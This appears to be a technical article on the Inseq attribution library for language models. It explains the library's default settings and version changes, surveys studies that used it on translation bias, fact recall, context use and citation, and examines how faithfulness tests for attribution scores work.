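Users can add their own quantities with `register_step_function`, documented in Inseq's *Main Functions*. Attention weights don't depend on any target function, so a contrastive call with the attention method gives the same heatmap as an ordinary one. Inseq prints a warning when this happens.

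Layer attribution scores the vector at each position in a chosen layer instead of the token's embedding. That vector mixes information from several tokens, so a high score at the position of "Tower" might be due to "Eiffel". For translation models, the layer methods can score only the source side, and Inseq raises an error if the user also asks for scores on the prefix.

### Defaults that shape the heatmap

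Many of Inseq's default settings affect what a heatmap seems to show. The most important is the rescaled L2 norm for gradient methods. Before version 0.3.3, Inseq added up each vector's entries instead, so scores could be negative.

Users can call `result.show(aggregator="sum", normalize=False)` to get signed scores. This also makes the completeness check possible for Integrated Gradients. The default heatmap can't be used for this check because its columns always add up to 1, even when far too few steps were used. Inseq can return the remaining error, called the convergence delta, alongside the scores.

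Because every column has the same total, the scores also don't show how strongly each output token depended on the input. Users can partly correct for this with `weight_attributions`, which multiplies each column by a step score, such as the token's probability. Weighting by probability emphasizes high-probability tokens, but these don't necessarily depend much on the prompt.

Inseq keeps the signs of occlusion scores and does not rescale them. If deleting "milk" lowers the probability of *Milch* by 0.65, its occlusion score is 0.65. A saliency score of 0.65 would instead mean that "milk" had 65% of that column's total. Putting the two heatmaps side by side therefore compares different quantities, which is unfortunate in a library designed for fair comparisons between methods.

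Whether Inseq scores the prefix depends on the model. For a translation model, it scores only the source text unless the user sets `attribute_target=True`, so by default the source scores make up the whole column. In the invented translation matrix from the beginning, "milk" had a score of 0.45 for *Milch* and the prefix had a total of 0.38. Without the prefix, the score for "milk" would rise to $0.45/0.62 = 0.73$, even though the model had not changed.

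For a decoder-only model, the prompt and the prefix are always in the same column, so the prompt's share can shrink as the answer gets longer. Since version 0.6.0, the column also includes the start token if the model uses one. This token acts as an attention sink, so it might take up 0.80 of the column and leave 0.20 for all the words.

When Inseq added attention-weight attribution in version 0.3.3, it averaged the heads of the last layer by default. Version 0.5.0 moved this step into the general code for combining scores, which by default averages over all heads in all layers. The same line of code can therefore produce different heatmaps in different versions.

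Averaging more heads also makes it easier to miss an important one. The French translation model has 6 layers with 8 heads each. If one head gives a source token a weight of 0.96 and the other 47 give it nothing, the average is only 0.02. Users can select single heads and layers instead.

### Merging pieces of words

Inseq's aggregators combine scores along any dimension of the matrix. They can merge word pieces into words, words into sentences, or the entries of an embedding into one score. Inseq doesn't merge word pieces by default, so the heatmap for the example above has separate rows for "In", "se" and "q".

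When a user merges a span of tokens, Inseq keeps the score with the largest absolute value, with its sign intact, so 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7. This avoids favouring words or sentences that have many tokens. But it also discards the scores of all the other tokens in the span, and merged rows no longer add up to 1.

The order of the steps can matter too. Suppose a word has two pieces with score vectors $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. Merging the pieces first gives $(3, 4)$, whose norm is 5. Taking the norms first gives 3 and 4, and merging then keeps the larger value, 4. Sarti and colleagues describe the first order in their paper, but users can set either by chaining aggregators in a pipeline.

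A pair aggregator compares two finished heatmaps, such as those for two alternative translations. With default gradient scores, it compares norms that Inseq has already rescaled, so the result can differ from directly attributing the difference between the two outputs.

### Large models and the command line

Gradient methods need memory for the model and for the intermediate values of the backward pass. Inseq can work with quantised models, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32. In an example from the release notes, explaining the output of an 8-bit GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters took less than 6 gigabytes. The weights alone would take about 6 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Sarti and colleagues report minimal differences between 8-bit and full-precision scores, but they checked only one task, manually and on a small scale.

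Since version 0.5.0, Inseq has worked with Petals, a system that splits a large model across several computers. The documentation includes an example with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Gradient methods work with this setup, but methods that need access to the model's internals don't. Version 0.6.0 added support for several graphics processors in one machine.

Inseq also has three terminal commands, including `inseq attribute` for explaining single texts and `inseq attribute-dataset` for explaining a whole dataset. According to Inseq's documentation, both use saliency by default and leave rescaling off, whereas the Python interface rescales gradient scores when it displays them.

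The third command, `inseq attribute-context`, looks for outputs that depend on an earlier piece of text. In the release notes, GPT-2 continues "His colleagues asked him to come" after the context "George was sick yesterday." It writes "to the hospital. He said he was fine". The command then works in two stages:

1. It measures how much the context changed the model's probabilities at each generated token, using the KL divergence. Only "hospital" exceeds the threshold, with 0.548 against 0.428.
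2. It explains "hospital" by scoring the words of the context. Only "sick" exceeds the threshold, with 0.516 against 0.460.

Both thresholds are one standard deviation above the average score. They are relative to the other tokens in the same text, so the command will often highlight some tokens even when the context hardly mattered.

### Releases

The table lists the main changes to the library.

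| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.1 | December 2022 | First public release |
| 0.3.3 | January 2023 | Attention weights, L2 norms by default |
| 0.4.0 | February 2023 | Occlusion, LIME, 8-bit models, contrastive targets |
| 0.5.0 | December 2023 | Sequential Integrated Gradients, foils of different lengths, 4-bit models, Petals |
| 0.6.0 | April 2024 | Value zeroing, ReAGent, `attribute-context` |
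| 0.7.0 | February 2026 | Interactive visualisations, new aggregators |

Sarti and colleagues published Inseq 0.7.0 on 2 February 2026, almost 22 months after the previous version, and 0.7.1 on 6 March. Inseq's list of changes after version 0.6.0 includes support for several new model families, such as OLMo and Phi-3, and two bug fixes that affect older results. The attention method had turned some weights of zero into missing values, and value zeroing had failed on models such as Gemma unless the user switched them to a different attention implementation.

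Inseq's defaults and bugs have changed between versions, so a heatmap is hard to reproduce without the version number. In the README, Inseq's developers ask researchers to state it in their papers.

### Other libraries

Inseq supports only models in the Transformers framework, so Captum remains the better choice for other models. Captum has also gained functions for generative language models, which Miglani and colleagues described in 2023. Inseq offers ready-made contrastive targets, aggregators and methods that Captum lacked in 2024, such as value zeroing and ReAGent.

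Two older tools concentrate on visual exploration. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) is a graphical interface for studying a model's behaviour on a whole dataset. Sarti and colleagues found it hard to learn and noted that it needs extra code to work with Transformers models. They consider Ecco, which shows a model's internals interactively, closer to Inseq, but think Ecco is better for looking at individual examples and Inseq for repeated measurements. These judgements were made in 2023 by a competing project, so they may be out of date.

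Interpreto, a December 2025 tool from the group for-sight-ai, overlaps most with Inseq. It also works with Transformers models and can explain either a generated text or one the user supplies. Some of its defaults avoid problems described above. It leaves out special tokens such as the start token, and it shows positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue.

Interpreto also includes metrics for faithfulness, which Inseq does not have. Inseq's developers write in their FAQ that they don't plan to add such metrics because they want to keep the library focused. They were planning to work with the team behind ferret, a library for testing explanations. Inseq users can check whether several methods agree, but methods that agree can still be wrong about the model.

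Sarti and colleagues warn against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings or showing them to a product's users. A bank, for instance, should not show a rejected applicant a heatmap as the reason for the decision. Sarti and colleagues note that the methods come with no clear guarantee of identifying what a model is doing, and that people tend to see their own expectations in the results. They advise researchers to validate each result separately.

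## What have studies that used Inseq found?

The Inseq README lists 20 publications from 2023 to 2025 that used the toolkit, on subjects from dialogue and translation to chemical reactions. Most of the studies below combine attribution scores with facts about the model's outputs, such as how often it writes "he". The researchers' choice of attribution method affects only the conclusions they drew from the scores.

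### Turkish occupations

Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it", so a system that translates into English often has to pick a gender that the source doesn't specify. In the paper that introduced Inseq, Sarti and colleagues put 49 occupations into the sentence *O bir …* ("He/She is a …") and translated them with a MarianMT model. Five of the 49 translations used "she", and none used a neutral wording.

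They then computed how much the Turkish pronoun and the occupation contributed to the English pronoun, and used Kendall's τ to compare the scores with US labour statistics. One comparison used how far each occupation is from an equal split between men and women. The other compared the difference between the scores for "he" and "she" with the percentage of women in the occupation. Asterisks mark correlations with p < 0.05.

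| Method | *o*, uneven split | Occupation, uneven split | *o*, "he" against "she" | Occupation, "he" against "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | −0.16 | 0.25* | 0.23* | 0.00 |
| Input × Gradient | −0.11 | 0.22* | 0.22* | −0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

According to saliency and Input × Gradient, the occupation mattered more when one gender dominated it, which suggests that the model relied on stereotypes. Integrated Gradients showed no significant link. Too few integration steps can't explain the difference, because Sarti and colleagues used enough to keep the completeness error below 0.05. The two methods that agree are also closely related, since both use the gradient at the same point.

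The columns comparing "he" with "she" are harder to interpret because the significant correlations are for *o*, which is the same word in every sentence and has no gender, while the occupation's scores have no significant correlations. The strongest correlation in the study, −0.44, is between the percentage of women and the difference in probability between the two pronouns, which can be calculated without an attribution method.

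An English-to-Dutch example shows how a heatmap can suggest an experiment. The multilingual model M2M-100 translated "The teacher loses her job" with *zijn* ("his") in place of "her". Input × Gradient gave "teacher" a score of only 0.03 for *zijn*, but gave 0.13 to *leraar*, the masculine noun that the model had just written. When Sarti and colleagues replaced *leraar* with the neutral *leerkracht*, the probability of *haar* ("her") rose by 0.20. That is evidence that the masculine noun contributed to the mistake, whichever method produced the heatmap. (The highest score for *zijn*, 0.21, went to "her", but the score is a norm and so has no direction.)

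### Locating a fact inside GPT-2

The other case study in the Inseq paper scores activations inside the model instead of input tokens. In 2022, Meng and colleagues had studied where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Paris". Their method, causal tracing, works like this:

1. Corrupt the embeddings of the subject, "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes less likely.
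2. Run the model again, but restore the original activation at one position in one layer.
3. Measure how much of the probability of "Paris" comes back.

Every combination of position and layer needs its own run. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token sentence takes 480 runs.

Sarti and colleagues used Inseq to score every combination with one forward and one backward pass. Their method, Contrastive Attribution Tracing, compares the correct answer, "Paris", with a wrong one such as "Rome". It multiplies each activation by the gradient of the difference between the two with respect to that activation.

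The scores, averaged over 1,000 factual statements, produced a map that closely matched that of Meng and colleagues. Both maps highlight the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, and the last token of the subject in earlier layers.

Agreement with a method that changes the model's activations is better support than agreement between two gradient methods. But gradients are reliable only for small changes, and replacing a corrupted activation with the original is a large change. Restoring a high-scoring activation might therefore fail to bring back "Paris", while restoring a low-scoring one might bring it back. Two averaged maps can also look alike even when the maps for individual statements differ.

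Sarti and colleagues acknowledge that their method is an approximation and lacks the causal guarantees of causal tracing. It seems most useful for choosing which of the 480 combinations to test by restoring them.

### Translations that depend on earlier sentences

PECoRe is the method behind Inseq's `attribute-context` command. It first finds the output tokens that depend on the context, then traces each one to words in that context. Suppose earlier sentences are about a group of women, and the model translates "Are they at the hotel?" as *Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?* The first stage should pick out *elles*. The second stage compares *elles* with a foil, *ils*, which is what the model would have written after *Sont-* without the context.

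Sarti and colleagues tested this on English-to-French translations in which people had marked both the context-dependent words and the words that explain them. The data included 250 film and television subtitles with ambiguous pronouns (SCAT+) and 400 handwritten DiscEval-MT examples, which test either pronouns or the choice between two meanings of a word. They fine-tuned three translation models to use up to four preceding sentences. The table shows the share of ambiguous words that the largest OpusMT model translated correctly.

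| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Correct only with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAT+ | 16% | 83% | 58% |
| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 41% | 68% | 31% |
| DiscEval-MT, word meanings | 31% | 38% | 10% |

On SCAT+, the difference between 83% and 58% means that the model could have translated a quarter of the pronouns correctly without any context. For example, it might have used the masculine by default where the masculine happened to be right. A faithful method may then find no cue in the context, although a person would mark one, so perfect agreement with people isn't desirable.

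The likelihood ratio and P-CXMI agreed well with the human labels when the translation needed context, but less well on the full test sets. Sarti and colleagues examined the apparent mistakes and found that several were words that did depend on the context. Nobody had marked these words because they were unrelated to the ambiguity the dataset was designed to test.

For tracing, the PECoRe study compared gradient norms with two versions of attention, the average over all heads and the single head that agreed best with the human labels. Gradient norms were the most robust. The best head's agreement with the labels fell the most when tracing started from tokens found by PECoRe instead of tokens marked by people. Choosing that head also requires human labels. Agreement varied a lot between examples for all the methods.

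A different attribution method could easily change which context words PECoRe selects, but not which tokens count as context-dependent, because PECoRe identifies those tokens only by comparing probabilities. The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients or occlusion.

When applied to translations without labels, PECoRe found some strange uses of context. One model translated a rugby score of "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe linked this to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. In another passage, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The model called the royal pair *elles*, as if both were women, and PECoRe traced the pronoun to the market women. These explanations are plausible, but that doesn't show they are faithful to how the model produced the translations. A direct test would be to change "10:00" to "ten o'clock" and see whether the colon disappears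 from the score.

### From context words to cited documents

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, which applies the same procedure to retrieved documents to produce citations that reflect what the model relied on. For each answer token that depends on the documents, MIRAGE scores the document tokens by their contrastive gradient norm. The foil is the token the model would have preferred without the documents, but the probabilities of the answer token and the foil both come from the run with the documents. MIRAGE keeps either the three highest-scoring document tokens or the top 5%, and the answer sentence cites every document that contains a kept token. The method takes two forward passes, plus one backward pass for each answer token that depends on the documents.

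The first test used XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual questions in five languages. People had judged whether each retrieved document supported the answer of a small question-answering model. The dataset doesn't preserve the order of the documents, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them up to 200 times until the model produced the recorded answer. This worked for 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples. They compared MIRAGE with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model that predicts whether one text entails another. The table shows each method's percentage agreement with the human judgements, with MIRAGE keeping the top 5% of tokens.

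| Method | Bengali | Telugu | Average of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, original text | 33.8 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| TRUE, after translation into English | 82.6 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| MIRAGE, threshold taken from each answer | 81.7 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| MIRAGE, threshold tuned on 142 labelled examples | 84.4 | 88.9 | 86.7 |

MIRAGE matches human judgments about as well as TRUE combined with a translation system, and it needs neither of them. But people judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model used it, so a method that faithfully identifies what the model used should sometimes disagree with them.

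A second experiment gives a hint of how much the gradients contributed. On all 4,720 examples, Qi and colleagues gave the model one document at a time and only checked whether the document changed the probabilities of the answer. That uses no attribution method, yet agreement was 86.9% with a tuned threshold and 82.7% without. The two sets of examples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gradients don't seem to be responsible for most of the agreement. They are still useful for finding the relevant document when several are in the prompt together. (Judges trained for this task did better on the full set. A fine-tuned PaLM 2 reached 94.1%.)

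The other test used ELI5, a set of Reddit questions that call for longer answers. Two seven-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and LLaMA 2 Chat, wrote answers with their own citations. Qi and colleagues removed those citations and used MIRAGE to add new ones to the same text. No human labels were available, so they used TRUE to assess whether the cited documents supported each sentence.

| Model | Citations by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
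|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | the model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | the model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Most of the improvement is in recall. In preliminary tests, both models left more than half of their sentences without a citation, so recall had plenty of room to improve. For LLaMA 2, MIRAGE found more supporting documents but also cited more documents that TRUE classified as unnecessary.

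TRUE isn't a reliable judge of faithfulness either. In one example, Zephyr generated the claim that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document that says the code can stop a siren that has already gone off. TRUE accepted the citation, but MIRAGE found no influence from any document. Qi and colleagues agree with MIRAGE's result because stopping an alarm is different from preventing one. In the main evaluation, this result would have lowered MIRAGE's score.

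Qi and colleagues used only gradient norms and warn that the choice of attribution method can significantly affect how faithful the citations are. They suggest attention rollout, value zeroing and ALTI-Logit as alternatives that need less compute, but leave testing them to future work.

### A pronoun that translators underuse

Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, studied sentences that do reveal a person's gender. They used WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that each mention two people by occupation and use a pronoun for one of them. In "The mechanic fixed the problem for the editor and she charged a thousand dollars", the mechanic is a woman, so the Spanish translation should be *la mecánica*.

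Flan-T5 and mT0 are models trained to follow written instructions. Their largest versions, with 11 and 13 billion parameters, were both more accurate for men than for women in German and Spanish, by 21 percentage points for Flan-T5 and 62 for mT0.

Attanasio and colleagues then used Inseq to compute Integrated Gradients scores for the English pronoun's contribution to the translated occupation. For women, the score was about 14% lower in wrong translations than in correct ones, but for men there was no consistent difference. In sentences with "they", the pronoun's score was also lower when Flan-T5 produced a masculine form (a median of 0.09) than when it produced a feminine one (0.16).

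They conclude that the models systematically overlook the pronoun when they get the gender wrong. This conclusion is too strong, since a 14% reduction would only lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.17. The score also predicts accuracy poorly across models. In Spanish, for women in stereotypically male occupations, the pronoun's average score was 0.201 for mT0, which got 12% right, and 0.174 for Flan-T5, which got 39% right. A high norm shows that the output is sensitive to the pronoun, but not whether the pronoun pushes it towards the right gender.

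The study used only Integrated Gradients, with 16 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues had needed at least 100 for their translation system. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, Integrated Gradients also did much worse than Input × Gradient on a smaller Flan-T5. With another method, the 14% difference might be larger or disappear.

Attanasio and colleagues looked for sentences where the pronoun had a very low attribution score, translated four by hand and put them at the start of the prompt. In Spanish, this raised Flan-T5's accuracy from 65.1% to 72.2%, compared with 68.9% for four randomly chosen sentences. In German, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.8%, compared with 67.4% for random sentences, but the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences grew from 1.2 to 10.4 points.

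Anyone can verify the gain in accuracy without trusting Integrated Gradients. It is less certain that the attribution scores picked better examples than random selection would. Each sentence contains a second occupation whose gender is unknown, and Attanasio and colleagues tried translating these occupations as all feminine, all masculine or a random mixture. They reported the best of the three versions in each language for their own method, but only the mixture for randomly selected sentences.

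### Current models

More recent papers also use Inseq as a component of other systems. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface that computes a heatmap with saliency, Integrated Gradients or occlusion. A second language model then receives an image of the heatmap and a list of the most influential tokens, and explains them in words. This makes the result easier to read, but any errors in the heatmap carry over into the explanation, which may also add new ones. If the three methods disagree, a user could get a different but equally fluent explanation of the same answer from each.

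The choice of method can also depend on which methods run on the model being studied. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* used Inseq to compute the scores of competing methods, but could not apply ReAGent to a Llama model. It also left the OLMo models out of the comparison because its version of Inseq didn't support them.

Sarti also worked on *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026), a study of current reasoning models. The study stopped a model's reasoning after each sentence, made it answer immediately and recorded its confidence, instead of scoring tokens. It tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on mathematics, logic and science questions.

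Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often settled on its final answer after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. The models often went on to generate doubts and checks, but these had little effect on the answer.

This result doesn't depend on any attribution method, and it suggests a case where attribution could mislead. If the last reasoning sentence repeats an answer the model reached much earlier, that sentence could get a high attribution score for the final answer, even though removing it wouldn't change that answer.

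Interventions also depend on researchers' choices. Scalena and colleagues kept only cases in which the model needed its reasoning to get the answer and the reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. They also tested gpt-oss-20b by changing 20% of the numbers in its reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the jump in confidence, but in only 61% when they came before it. When they changed numbers before the jump, they also removed all the later reasoning, so the model could not notice and correct the altered numbers. Some of the difference may therefore come from the missing text.

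## How can one test whether an attribution reflects the model?

The correct attribution scores for a real prompt are unknown, so most tests check a prediction that follows from the scores being evaluated. For example, if two tokens produced the answer, the model should still give that answer when only those tokens are kept, but not when they are removed.

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the output given the whole input $x$, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. The standard measures, from a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, are

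$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

where $x \setminus T_k$ is the input without those tokens. Good scores give a high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a low sufficiency.

Suppose a model reads "capital of France is" and gives *Paris* a probability of 0.90. Method A ranks the tokens "France", "capital", "is", "of". Method B ranks them "is", "France", "capital", "of". The table gives invented probabilities of *Paris* as we delete tokens from the top of each ranking, or insert them into an empty input in the same order.

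| Tokens deleted or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deletion | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| B, deletion | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| A, insertion | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| B, insertion | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

With $k = 2$, comprehensiveness is 0.88 for A and 0.85 for B, which hardly separates them. With $k = 1$ it is 0.80 and 0.20. Deletion and insertion curves avoid the choice of $k$ by averaging over all of them. The better ranking has the lower deletion curve and the higher insertion curve. (Some papers plot how often the answer changes instead of its probability, which turns both curves upside down.)

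These tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, one of the four tests in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also uses their size. It removes random sets of tokens and compares the drop that the scores predict with the actual drop:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\Big(\sum_i m_i A_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_m)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is removed and 0 if not, $A_i$ is its score, and $x_m$ is the altered input. If "France" scores 0.80 and "capital" scores 0.30, the predicted drop for removing both is 1.10. The actual drop is 0.88, so the squared error is about 0.05. This test puts Inseq's default gradient scores at a disadvantage because they are shares of a column rather than predicted drops.

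### Text with holes

Without "France" and "capital", the model has to continue "of is". As with occlusion, the probability falls partly because the gaps make the input odd, so a method can score well by picking tokens whose removal breaks the sentence.

Jantsch and colleagues limit the damage by removing tokens only from the supporting passage or the film review, leaving the instructions and the words just before the answer intact. They still replace the removed embeddings with zeros, which they acknowledge may distort the results. They checked their method's scores for attention heads against activation patching, which overwrites a head's output with its output from another run. Over 1,024 heads and 200 sentences, the correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. This agreement supports their scores for heads but doesn't check their ranking of input tokens.

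Another way to avoid testing a model on gaps it never saw in training is to train a new model on text that already has them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this method, called "remove and retrain", for image classifiers in 2019. But the new model may learn to use features that the original ignored, so the result partly reflects the data rather than the original model.

Removal tests also favor some methods over others. Occlusion computes exactly the drop that comprehensiveness measures, so at $k = 1$ no other method can score higher if the test removes tokens the same way occlusion does. That would be true even if the gaps left by removed tokens distorted all of occlusion's scores.

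### Keeping the same amount of text

Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, used a softer test in 2024. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a token that scores 0.9 survives nine times out of ten. The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary have moved, using the Hellinger distance. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to go, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

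$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft-NS and Soft-NC are the soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. In Huang and Chan's version of the test, each embedding is still either whole or zero in any one run, so the input still has gaps.

Their main objection is that a method can get a better Soft-NS just by giving higher scores. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, and another gives the square roots of those, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Both rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 1.91 tokens on average and the second keeps 2.7. The second is therefore likely to get a better Soft-NS simply because the model sees more of the prompt.

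Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise each method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In the example, $\alpha = 2$ turns the second set of scores into the first. They repeat the test for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and report the area under the resulting curve. The correction can't bring every set of scores to every target, because a score of exactly 0 stays 0 for any positive $\alpha$. A method that gives half the tokens 0 can't reach a target above 0.5.

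The table shows the effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Words kept without correction | Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Input × Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
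| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

After the correction, random scores drop from second place to last, while attention and value zeroing rise from the bottom two places to the top two. The corrected values are close together, from 0.551 for random scores to 0.603 for the best method, so most of the result reflects how much text was left rather than which words.

On the corrected Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM has the best average over five datasets for both Llama and Mistral, but for Llama this depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Grad-ELLM scores 2.40 on BoolQ, while no method reaches 1 on the other four datasets. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because a damaged text may disturb the output more than an empty one. Without BoolQ, value zeroing and attention lead with 0.57 each, and Grad-ELLM comes fourth with 0.55. With BoolQ included, random scores average 0.779, ahead of attention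 at 0.768 and value zeroing at 0.766, which makes it hard to trust Soft-NC as a measure of faithfulness.

Huang and Chan also ran a version that reuses the attention weights from the intact text, so removing a token takes away the content it supplies but can't redirect attention. In this version, Grad-ELLM falls to seventh of nine methods on Llama's Soft-NC. Neither version is wrong. Recomputing the attention weights measures what the model would do with the altered text, while reusing them measures what each token supplied in the original run.

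### Planting the answer

Because it is usually unknown which tokens a model relies on, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, trained text classifiers for which they knew the answer. They inserted an artificial token into some of the training examples and made it determine the label, regardless of the rest of the text. After training, they checked that the classifier followed the inserted token, then counted how often each attribution method ranked that token at the top. Harder versions used combinations of tokens.

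Some popular methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcut. The plain gradient norm worked very well on BERT, although many researchers had considered it too crude. This result supports Inseq's choice of the L2 norm, at least for classifiers.

A planted token is easy to identify because it decides the label on its own. A method that identifies it may still fail when the evidence is spread over a whole paragraph. The test also needs a specially trained model, so the result may not apply to the model someone wants to explain.

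For text generation, researchers can plant the answer in the prompt instead of changing the model. The long-text tasks of Pan et al. and Liang et al. work this way, as does the test in which Cohen-Wang et al. hid malicious instructions. If the planted value is arbitrary, a model that reports it correctly must have used the line that contains it. That is stronger evidence than a person's opinion about which words matter. But the question and the formatting instructions also influenced the output, so a method that gives them high scores isn't necessarily wrong.

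### Teaching a student with attribution scores

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, use another model as the judge. Their idea is that if an attribution matrix captures how a translation system connects source and target words, it should help a second model to produce the same translation. The procedure, published in March 2026, is:

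1. Take a trained translation system, the teacher, and use Inseq to compute the attribution matrix for a source sentence and its English translation. Rescale each column to run from 0 to 1.
2. Train a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs. Combine the matrix with the raw attention scores in the student's encoder, before the softmax.
3. Give the student unseen source sentences together with their matrices, and compare its translations with the reference translations.

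The teachers were Marian-MT, with about 74 million parameters, and the multilingual model mBART, with 610 million. The source languages were German, French and Arabic. The student had the same general design as Marian-MT. The main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with the reference. A second measure, based on characters, gave similar results.

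Without attribution scores, students reached a BLEU of about 26 for German, 27 for French and 41 for Arabic. The table shows each method's average BLEU gain across the three languages when the student multiplied its attention scores by the matrix. In the last column, the student had to reproduce Marian-MT's translation instead of a human one, and the baselines were higher, at 55, 53 and 59.

| Method | Marian-MT, human translation | mBART, human translation | Marian-MT, its own translation |
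|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 25.0 | 31.6 | 24.2 |
| Attention | 24.8 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| Layer Gradient × Activation | 14.5 | 13.6 | 18.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.0 | 8.6 | 16.1 |
| Saliency | 10.8 | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 10.8 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Input × Gradient | 10.6 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| GradientSHAP | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

For French, Marian-MT's attention weights more than doubled BLEU, from 27.0 to 55.8. Layer Gradient × Activation is Input × Gradient applied to the encoder's last layer instead of the embeddings, so the choice of layer accounts for the difference between 14.5 and 10.6. The other gradient methods might also have done better at that layer.

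Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tried adding, averaging and replacing. Multiplying worked best in almost every case, and averaging was usually worst. The choice of operation mattered most for mBART's attention weights, which fall mainly on the last source token. For German, adding the weights lowered BLEU from 26.1 to 25.0, while multiplying raised it to 39.0. Changing only four of the student's eight heads per layer made little difference.

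They also injected random and roughly diagonal matrices, which lowered BLEU by 2 to 4 points. The gains therefore depend on the matrices' contents.

### Faithfulness or a good hint?

The student receives the matrix before it generates any text. The matrix has one column for every token of the target translation, so it reveals the translation's length. The high scores in each column also show roughly which source word the next target word comes from, and so the word order. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the setting an oracle and describing the matrix as a memory from which the student can reconstruct the target.

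In an extreme case, the columns of a matrix could encode the vocabulary number of each target token. A student could learn to read the code and translate perfectly, although the matrix would contain nothing about how the teacher works. Real attribution methods aren't designed to do this, but the test can't distinguish a faithful matrix from one that happens to reveal more of the answer.

This worry is practical because of where the attribution matrix is injected. The encoder's attention connects source tokens with other source tokens, while the matrix connects source tokens with target tokens. Combining the two entry by entry matches positions by number, so the scores for the fifth target token are applied to the fifth source token, whichever word that is. Here the matrix can hardly be explaining which source words to attend to. It seems more likely to be giving the student information about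 the target.

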